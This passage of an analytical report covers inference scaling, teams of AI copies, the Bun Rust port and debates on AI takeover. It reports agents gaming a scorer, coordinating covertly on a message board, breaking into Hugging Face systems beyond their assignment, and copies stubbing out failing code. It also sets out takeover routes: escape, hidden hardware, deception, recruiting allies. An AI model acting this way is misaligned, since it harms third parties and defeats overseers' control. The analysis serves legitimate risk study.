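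The earlier conversion of person-years into tokens assumed 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 for an hour of human work. AISI finds that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. That is at least 30 times the assumed rate for the hour and about 700 times for a 40-hour week. Both are within the earlier table's allowance of up to 1,000 times. The finding comes from cyber and software tasks, and AISI has not tested whether it holds in other fields.

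### Which tasks reward longer computing

McFadyen and colleagues compared five other kinds of task using the same set-up and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows how much the average score rose when they raised the token limit above its usual level.

| Test | Usual limit | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
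| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (advice in medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software scores rose little because the usual token limits are already high. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, a range those limits already allow, raised scores on the software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times the tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or missing.

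In half of the attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering again raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Outside a test, nobody has an answer key to provide such feedback. In the attempts without feedback, the researchers had to decide which answer to count. Counting only the first or last answer, instead of the best, lowered the medical scores most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

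When a model lacks published knowledge, looking it up may help more than thinking longer. A small model with access to a library or the internet does not have to remember every fact, but it still has to recognise which facts matter and combine them correctly. The researchers did not test how well small models do this.

When only a physical experiment can check the answer, falling compute prices don't make the checking cheaper. At the success rate of the bacterial-virus designs, a team has to build about 50 for a 95% chance of one that works. A program that predicted which designs would work could act as an imperfect verifier. If it rejected nine in ten bad designs and kept every good one, the share of working designs would rise from about one in 18 to more than one in three, and about seven builds would be enough. But such a program has to learn from experimental results, which more inference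 compute cannot produce.

| Kind of task | What checks the answer | What a small model can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and board games | Fixed rules, with no false positives | A great deal, if it can take every step at all |
| Code and software flaws | Running the program | A great deal, up to the quality of the test |
| Competition mathematics | A trained verifier | Enough to match models 10 to 135 times its size, with weaker results on hard problems |
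| Long tasks with many steps | Partial checks along the way | Some, though stronger models gain more from the same budget |
| Expert judgement, such as medical advice | No dependable test | Very little |
| Physical design | An experiment | Little, unless reliable predictions already exist |

Ord argues that inference scaling could make some kinds of misuse easier. Someone who needs a model to do only a few tasks well, such as providing information for a chemical or biological weapon, can use a huge amount of computing on each, so more models become good enough. The argument is strongest for finding software flaws and weaker for biological weapons, where a confident wrong answer wastes months of laboratory work.

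## Do many copies working together achieve what one copy cannot?

Many copies can make repeated attempts at one task, or they can divide a task among themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a similar distinction between running agents in parallel and giving them different roles. A workforce depends on division of labour, which has limits that repeated attempts do not.

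### Work that has to happen in order

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the best that division of labour can do. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of:

**1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)**

| Share of the job that must happen in sequence | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
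|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose a job takes one copy 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours have to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. A thousand copies would finish in about 101 hours. One copy running 50 times faster would finish in 20 hours, because it also speeds up the sequential steps.

But if the 100 hours are physical waiting, such as time for cells to grow, the fast copy would need 118 hours, slightly more than the thousand ordinary copies would.

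If human thought runs at 10 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, 50 times human speed is 500 tokens a second, which specialised chips can already exceed. But AI agents use far more tokens than that assumption implies. An agent that has to write a million tokens to do an hour of human work needs 33 minutes at 500 tokens a second, so it is only about twice as fast as the person. Agents' token totals usually include text they reread, which takes less time than writing.

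Human review can also be the part of a job that more copies don't speed up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* applies Amdahl's law to Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. If review was 10% of the original work and people still do all of it, no number of copies can make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

### Researchers who step on each other's toes

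Growth economists have a separate reason to doubt that a thousand researchers do a thousand times the work of one. In a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. A value below 1 means that researchers "step on each other's toes", for instance by pursuing the same idea at the same time. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 copies do the work of 100, and if it is 0.75, they do the work of 1,000. The right value is uncertain for people, and nobody seems to have measured it for copies of one AI model.

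Extra speed has no such penalty, since a copy that thinks ten times faster does not duplicate its own work. If *N* copies each run at speed *v*, their research output is proportional to *v* × *N*^λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and some hardware can run 10,000 copies at normal speed. Together they produce 100 times the output of one copy at normal speed. If the same hardware could instead run 100 copies at 100 times the speed, they would produce 1,000 times that output.

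Real chips limit how far copies can be traded for speed, because they work efficiently only when many copies share them. With λ at 0.5 and Epoch AI's idealized speeds for a 72-chip rack, 870 copies would produce about twice as much research as 100. Doubling the number to 1,740 would cut that output by 30%, because each copy would run at half the speed. Output therefore peaks near the number of copies that keeps the rack's arithmetic circuits fully busy.

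Neither model includes the effort of communicating. If every member of a team has to talk to every other, eight members need 28 channels and 1,200 need about 719,000. Organisations avoid this by appointing managers or posting notices that everybody can read, but then each member knows less about what the others are doing.

### Experiments with one agent and with teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave a team the same total budget of reasoning tokens as an agent working alone. They tried four kinds of team:

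- *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and also lets the members talk directly.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each of six tests, and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

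| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
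| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a lone agent made an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and had another check an inventory that all of them could already see. The team used up its budget on discussion, although the task needed only one agent.

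Teams also used 1.6 to 5 times as many tokens as single agents for the same number of successes. The number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, rose faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which a team of *n* agents takes about 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns. It predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 that a single agent took.

In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven and a stronger one did best with fewer. The results also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain. That threshold is less certain than the differences between tasks, because the corresponding term in the statistical model became only a "directional pattern" when Kim and colleagues accounted for all the data coming from six tests.

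These experiments used small budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Four agents sharing that budget get about 1,200 tokens each, whereas the agents in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests used millions. The comparison shows whether a team uses the same small amount of compute better than one copy does. A team with plenty of compute might still do something that one copy could not.

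*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams each agent used more, so total token use rose faster than the number of agents. Someone in a hurry might still accept the extra token use if the larger team finished sooner.

In a longer and more successful experiment, nine Claude agents sharing an online forum closed 97% of a performance gap in a research problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They used 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000. Two people had closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the people, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of teamwork. A better comparison would be with one agent working for 800 hours,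 which would take 33 days.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used copies of Claude to rewrite all 535,496 lines in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, which handed out tasks to as many as 64 copies at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result, but the finished code is public and users have run it.

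The work was easy to divide because the old program consisted of 1,448 files that already specified what the new one should do. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two of the 11 days. The copies spent much of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compilation errors and then making the code pass Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks.

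Two minutes into the first full run, copies that shared one working folder began undoing one another's changes. Sumner banned commands that affected the whole project and split the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own folder. Later, when functions would not compile, copies replaced them with empty placeholders. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing copies, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

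Sumner also planned the translation with Claude for three hours, tried the process on three files before starting the rest, and read much of the output. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He checked that the tests were really running, and he decided when to adopt the new version. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all.

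The 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, an average of about 730 a second, or 11 a second per copy. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would have needed 80 days for the writing alone. On a specialised chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second, it would have needed eight days, plus time to read and to wait for tests. Finishing the port in 11 days therefore required either many copies or a very fast one, but a single ordinary copy could probably have done it given more time.

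We can also check the earlier conversion of person-years into tokens against the port. Sumner estimated the port at three person-years of work, and the copies wrote about three times as many tokens as the conversion gives for that much work. Including the text they read, most of it reread many times, they used 79 billion tokens, about 360 times as many as the conversion gives. This cost about $165,000 at API prices.

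### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared message board. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a research organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

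Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed parts of the work on, and of 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also agreed on words for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they still came into conflict, and the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

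The attack grew out of that project. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and others hoped that information there would show how the scoring worked. The next morning, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds left what they were doing to join in, and by the afternoon about 700 were taking part. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer.

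OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that their data left out a small part of the activity.

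Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to risk breaking its own equipment or failing its own exercise. A lone agent that failed in this way could not have used what it learned, whereas the group lost one member and kept the information. Some agents acted as recruiters, seeking out others with little time left and urging them to volunteer.

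The break-in itself seems to have depended much less on the number of agents. One agent found both the credentials and the first weakness, and most of the 700 joined after that. Having more agents search made it more likely that one would find a way in, but a single agent with more time might also have found it. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A test that gave one agent as much compute as the 1,200 used together would help settle the question.

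Even 1,200 copies need little hardware. If the model were about the size of Kimi K2.6, 3 to 39 eight-chip servers could hold them all, depending on how much text each copy kept in memory.

### What copies have that a human team lacks

Copies start with the same skills and can start with the same memories, so a manager does not have to find out which copy is good at what. Operators can also correct a bad habit in every copy by editing one instruction, as Sumner did.

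That shared knowledge lasts only until the copies start different work, when each copy sees its own results and has to summarise them for the others. Kim and colleagues argue that these summaries lose information, and that a single agent avoids this loss by keeping everything in one memory. Human teams have the same problem, and their members can't start with identical memories.

Copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes, whereas 1,000 people checking a calculation will notice different things. If the correlation between checkers' errors is ρ (rho), the average judgement of *n* checkers is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 checkers, or even a million, are about as reliable as five independent ones.

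The Hugging Face agents made a shared mistake of this kind. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they did not use the method because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They spent days trying to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the answers would have passed.

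Giving copies different information can make them somewhat more independent. In the Bun port, reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasons for them, and caught serious errors that the compiler had not flagged. But most of the 19 faults that got through came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Copies of the same model may be especially likely to miss such errors together, although human reviewers could easily miss them too.

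Mixing different models, an obvious remedy, brought little benefit in a small trial by Kim and colleagues, who ran 13 mixed teams on the web-search test. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The trial covered only one kind of task, so mixed teams might do better where the main risk is that every member makes the same mistake.

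Copies may also lack independent judgement about whether to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A human conspiracy of that size would probably include people who refused or told somebody. Shared dispositions remove that protection if the model is willing to do harm, but they strengthen it if the model is unwilling, because a coordinator would struggle to find any copy that agreed.

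## Could a single very capable AI overpower humanity, or would it take a population?

The Hugging Face agents broke into one company's systems in an attack that lasted about two days. To overpower humanity, AIs would have to beat everyone who resisted and stay in control afterwards. Writers who think this is possible disagree about whether it would take a population of copies or one system far more capable than people. Their arguments mostly assume that the AI is trying to win, and Karnofsky leaves the question of whether it would try for later essays.

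### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could win, so superintelligence is not required. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The first human-level AI can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Its developer can run several hundred million copies on the hardware that trained it.
3. The copies earn money and make the software more efficient, so their number can grow into the billions.
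4. The copies cooperate with one another against people.
5. They find somewhere to run where people cannot shut them down.
6. Therefore a group with human skills, and numbers comparable to humanity's, could defeat it.

Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine 300 million highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

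The fifth premise needs the most support, because people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky gives examples of how AIs might prevent this. They might persuade, pay or threaten human allies to rent property for them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. They could then build up weapons at this "AI headquarters" until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. One critic adds that governments racing to build human-level AI may put it in hardened military sites with their own power supply, so the AIs would need less deception to get a headquarters.

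It is also uncertain whether AIs would cooperate. When readers asked why AIs with different goals would work together, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer. He thought there was at least a reasonably high chance that they would share many goals if developers built them by very similar processes. The Hugging Face incident supports this view for copies of one model, since more than 90% of the agents established on the message board joined the attack, but it provides no evidence about AIs from rival companies.

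Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people would stop the AIs in time, because the conflict could go from quiet to open fighting quickly, as civil wars do. A reader replied that people might also start fighting back quickly, since nearly everyone would want to stop an AI takeover.

The critic who brought up the military sites also doubts that anybody could use hundreds of millions of new workers within a year or two. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. Products would still need physical trials and regulatory approval before they made money. Drones watching a city are easier to manage in large numbers than researchers whose tasks depend on one another. The critic accepts that more capable AIs could act as supervisors, and thinks an AI takeover is plausible without that many workers.

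Karnofsky's own essay supports that last point. He considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs and leave most computers free. One AI could then break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and rent more hardware with the money it earned. In his account, overpowering humanity therefore still takes a population of AIs, but that population can start from one copy.

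### The argument from quality

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a large enough lead in the quality of thinking makes numbers secondary:

1. Human intelligence is not the upper limit. Computer components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and a machine is not confined to the size of a skull.
2. A system far above the human level could do things that no number of people could do, such as inventing weapons that nobody understands well enough to defend against.
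3. Such a system could also improve AI itself, so its lead would grow before rivals or governments responded.
4. Therefore the first system with a large enough lead could win, whether or not it began with many copies.

*Superintelligence 5*, in its summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the figure for hardware components, and thinking does not speed up by the same factor. A chip's circuits already switch millions of times faster than neurons, yet leading models write at roughly ten times the assumed speed of human thought.

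Some evidence suggests that numbers are a poor substitute for quality. In a comment on the guide, Phil Goetz reports that he counted significant advances in science and technology using four different lists, and that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He roughly guesses that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. That would put λ in Jones's growth model close to zero.

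Other readers suggested instead that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One physicist who works on graphene said each experiment he could publish had to be much harder than the one before. Lists of famous advances may also leave out recent ones. If Goetz is right that poor organisation is the bottleneck, AI copies that share their notes quickly might do better than people. If the remaining problems are harder, a population of average copies would gain less, and better copies might gain more.

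Corporations are the closest existing match to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though they fall far short of his definition. Companies with hundreds of thousands of employees do many things that no individual can, but none has come close to ruling the world, partly because their rivals are organisations of the same kind. An AI population would face the same limit unless it was much larger or better coordinated than its opponents.

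The second premise is the hardest to test. Humans dominate chimpanzees, so a big enough lead can be decisive, but nobody knows how big it has to be. How much of the AI's plan depends on experiments also matters. Game-playing programs became superhuman by playing millions of games at almost no expense, whereas a new weapon or manufacturing method has to work in the physical world, where each failure uses up time and materials. If advanced manufacturing takes a year of such trials, even a very capable system depends on ordinary supply chains for that year, which gives people that long to notice.

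### Does the number of copies matter if copies are cheap?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the question hardly matters. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they argue that getting a computer to do something at all is the hard part, and that doing it in bulk soon follows. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics, for example, needed the most expensive computers for only a few years. Once a company has a capable AI, it can copy the AI onto all its machines. So little time would pass between building an AI that could take over with a million copies and having a million copies.

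Developers' behaviour largely supports this. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's output implies that OpenAI was running about 2.2 million copies at 100 tokens a second within weeks of release. But a company can run a million copies only if each needs little computing. If the first AI capable of taking over needed 100 times as much computing for each task, running it in such numbers could be delayed by about two years at the growth rates given earlier.

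Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets of AI copies aren't all working in harmony. For the copies that serve customers to act together against humanity, they would have to share a hostile aim, or one of them would have to take over hardware that the others were using. If every copy of a model has the same hidden aim, the population is in place on the day the company releases it, whereas a single hostile copy starts with only the chips it is running on.

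### Human-level AI on a gaming computer

Byrnes argues that each copy might need very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at 20% of human speed or faster.

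By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. The estimate covers running the AI and assumes that researchers have already spent about three years making it efficient after the method became widely known. It rests on a calculation about the brain:

1. The brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons, called synapses, each of which passes a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second.
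2. If each signal does the work of about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most about 10^14 FLOP a second.
3. A computer need not imitate the neurons. Byrnes thinks that running the brain's method directly might save a further factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number.
4. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP a second, about the same as the figure in step 2.

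To illustrate the third step, he describes a programmer who wrote software to imitate a 1990 games console exactly. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, and the exact imitation struggled on a computer running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations ran the same games on ordinary computers in the 1990s.

Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. In June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorized 9,000 books, he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so if the true figure is near the new limit, most of the information would have to be stored in the computer's slower memory.

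Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers may miss one of the brain's methods and make up for it with far more computing. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second five years after its first demonstration, equal to about 3,600 of the graphics cards. Yudkowsky goes much further in the other direction and would not be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were ultimately enough.

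No existing AI settles the question. Kimi K2.6 needs at least seven H100s and is less capable than John von Neumann was. Byrnes estimates how much computing power an undiscovered method would need. The brain shows that some machine can be that capable with this much computing power, but not that anybody will soon build one from chips.

### "Brain in a box in a basement"

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever reach superintelligence. He instead expects a small group to find a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He thinks that once this algorithm begins to look impressive, turning it into a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, done in anywhere from almost no time to two years. The group would have little need for investors or customers, so the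 first superintelligence might escape onto the internet before anybody had used an earlier version for paid work.

The scenario also requires training to take little compute. Byrnes expects it to take a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at their full rated speed would finish in 12 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects.

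Karnofsky assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP a second, the same as Byrnes's upper limit. But he assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP, about 50 million times Byrnes's estimate. If training takes that much compute, whoever trains the AI already owns hardware for hundreds of millions of copies. If it takes as little as Byrnes thinks, the first AI may start with a handful of copies, but tens of thousands of groups could build one.

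Byrnes's scenario starts with a single AI, a "box in a basement", but it grows into a population of copies that plays a large part in overpowering humanity. He calls unsecured chips and unprotected money and people "free energy". An AI that steals some chips can run more or better copies, which are then better at getting more chips. Byrnes expects the result to resemble a million very fast von Neumanns who share their thoughts.

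Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, replied that less efficient versions would come first. He expects that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make progress smoother. He points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took years of work to reach their present level.

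The two also disagree about how long an AI would spend near the human level. Byrnes compares such an AI to AlphaZero, a program that took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to pass it. Greenblatt estimates from the records of a similar program that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times more computing if developers adjusted the program at each size. A developer with a large cluster could supply that much quickly, but somebody with ten chips could not.

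Greenblatt's order of events seems likelier, because people usually get a new method working inefficiently before they make it efficient. Byrnes's own 2023 estimate allowed three years for improving efficiency. In the 2025 scenario, that work happens while the method still looks unimportant, so nobody outside would see an inefficient early version. This is possible in a small research field with no investors, but large developers would have a strong incentive to try a promising method at a much larger scale.

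There is also less reason to share Byrnes's doubt about language models than there was in 2025. His example was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. The Bun port fits that doubt, because Sumner still had to correct the copies. But the Hugging Face agents, which were language models, organised a days-long attack that no person had assigned.

### Does physics rule out a sudden takeover?

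Jacob Cannell, who has worked on brain efficiency and AI hardware, accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects the idea that the danger would arrive suddenly. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that the brain is already close to the limit of energy efficiency for conventional computing hardware. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell replies that a synapse multiplies and adds signals, which takes far more energy than a simple binary operation, and that the brain also has to spend energy moving signals.

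He makes a similar claim about software. In his view, intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method and an enormous amount of training, so an AI could not find a trick for rewriting itself into something thousands of times better. He predicts that human-level AI needs roughly GPT-4's training compute and that superintelligence needs far more. He also thinks living cells are close to the limit for tiny machines, which would rule out much better artificial ones. People would then lose to AI slowly, as they became unable to compete economically.

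One calculation from the discussion around his essay assumes that one brain-equivalent of AI needs 10 chips and 10 kilowatts, and that a superintelligence that overpowers humanity needs 10 billion brain-equivalents, about one for each person. It would use 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, roughly 30 times the electricity the world generates. If AI hardware could become a million times more efficient, as Yudkowsky's claim would allow, it would need only 100 megawatts. This is why the two disagree so sharply about the physics of the brain.

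The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 10 billion. One participant thought 10 billion was at least 100,000 times too high. The person who proposed it replied that taking over the world would probably need less, and that the number was meant for a system that outthinks all of humanity. The table uses the same cost per brain-equivalent throughout.

| Brain-equivalents | Chips | Power |
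|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 300 million, Karnofsky's population | 3 billion | 3 terawatts |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |

OpenAI had the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so even on these assumptions, a single company could run 100,000 brain-equivalents. Karnofsky's population would need about 200 times the world's stock of chips at the start of 2026.

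Several readers objected that efficiency is the wrong test. A jet uses more energy per mile than a bird and still flies faster and carries more. An AI the size of a factory could likewise use far more energy than a brain and think far better. In the comments, Cannell agreed that energy would not tightly limit early human-level AI, but expected it to become a growing share of the cost. His argument therefore counts against Byrnes's cheap AI and a sudden leap through self-improvement, but not against a company or government that builds a very large system over several years.

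### Starting, winning and lasting

The positions are easier to compare if we divide a takeover into stages, because the number of copies is different for each.

To start a takeover, an AI would have to escape control and get hardware that nobody will switch off. Everyone who takes the danger seriously seems to accept that one copy, or a few, could do this. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent found both the credentials and the way to get data out. The AI has to be good enough to find a security hole, and it needs a machine that can hold it. Today that machine has eight chips, but Byrnes estimates that a stolen gaming computer could be enough.

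Whether one AI could overpower humanity depends on the kind of attack. Byrnes thinks that one or a few von Neumann-level AIs could probably arrange the release of a new and deadly pandemic. That would be a design-type catastrophe, and the earlier evidence on laboratory work suggests that the AI would depend heavily on people or robots. Beating opponents who respond takes much more. Suppose a rogue AI controls 10,000 H100-equivalents and the rest of the world turns its 15 million against it, giving the defenders 1,500 times as much computing power. If research output rises only with the square root of the number of copies, the defenders would produce about 39 times as much research. The rogue AI could match them if each of its copies were 39 times as productive as each of theirs.

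In this example, a modest lead in quality offsets a huge disadvantage in numbers. But work that divides easily, such as searching networks for intruders, would favour the defenders much more, though they would never use all their chips for defence. The most important factor is whose side the world's other AIs are on, since an AI that could recruit them would have numbers as well as quality.

**Lasting** means keeping the power stations, chip factories and mines running, or replacing them. An AI that doesn't care about its own future could skip this stage, as could a person who used an AI to cause mass death, but an AI with long-term plans would need it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to use human infrastructure until it has built something better. Running that infrastructure would take few copies if people obeyed the AI. It would be much harder for an AI that had killed most people,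 since electricity grids could fail within days.

Byrnes proposes a way around this. In the 2023 essay, he imagines one AI server, a solar panel and a remotely operated robot, which builds a second robot from old car parts. After 20 doublings, there would be about a million robots. Solar panels last for decades, and he thinks the AI could collect chips from abandoned houses and data centres. But he concedes that the scenario fails if each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

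Current hardware falls between those cases. An eight-chip server could run hundreds of copies and draws about 10 kilowatts, which would take more than 100 household solar panels and a large set of batteries. Powering a few such servers looks like a smaller obstacle than building robots that can repair themselves from scrap. The first robots would also have to exist already and keep working until they could make replacements. Nobody has shown that any machine can do this without human-run industry.

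| Stage | Copies needed | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | One or a few | How well computers are protected, and how much hardware one copy needs |
| Winning with a single weapon | Few | How much physical work people or robots must do |
| Winning against defenders | Thousands to hundreds of millions | The lead in quality, and whether other AIs join the attacker |
| Lasting with human workers | Few, if people obey | How long the AI can keep people cooperating |
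| Lasting without people | A few at first, if robots can multiply; otherwise many millions | Robots, spare parts and the hardware each copy needs |

Karnofsky's view that AI could overpower humanity without superintelligence is compatible with Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be sufficient. The two would conflict only if someone added that human-level copies could never win, or that a superintelligence would still need a population. Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree directly about quality, specifically how much better than a brain a machine could be for the same energy. Greenblatt and Byrnes mostly disagree about timing. Both accept that a very capable AI might eventually run on a small machine, but Greenblatt expects large, visible systems to arrive first. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about timing, that the time between one copy and a million is too short to matter.

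### What an observer would see

If Karnofsky is right, the number of copies would not look unusual, because companies would be openly running hundreds of millions of them for profit. The AIs would earn a growing share of the world's income and perhaps operate more vehicles and weapons. A few would misbehave, and people would correct them. The hostile aim would be hidden in copies that everybody knew about, so people could tell from a count of chips how bad a revolt could be, but not whether one was coming.

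If the quality argument is right, the important change would happen inside one developer. Outsiders might notice that it had moved many of its chips from serving customers to its own research, or that its products had suddenly become far better than its rivals'. If it kept its best system private, they might see only the shift in chips. The fleet would not need to grow. If Yudkowsky and Soares are also right about copying, testing a new model before its release would give a better warning than counting the copies the developer ran afterwards.

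Byrnes's scenario would produce the fewest warning signs. Researchers would publish papers about small experimental programs, which few people would think important, and one group would use about ten chips for a couple of weeks. Signs might appear only after the AI escaped, as thefts of computing time or a jump in the price of rented chips. If Greenblatt is right instead, somebody would run the new method on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could run it in a basement.

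On Cannell's view, the evidence would build up over years in ordinary statistics. Data centres would use more electricity, pay for office work would fall, and people would own less of the economy. Hardly any of it would look like an attack, and each step would probably be legal.

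## If dangerous models become small, does their total demand for compute still reveal them?

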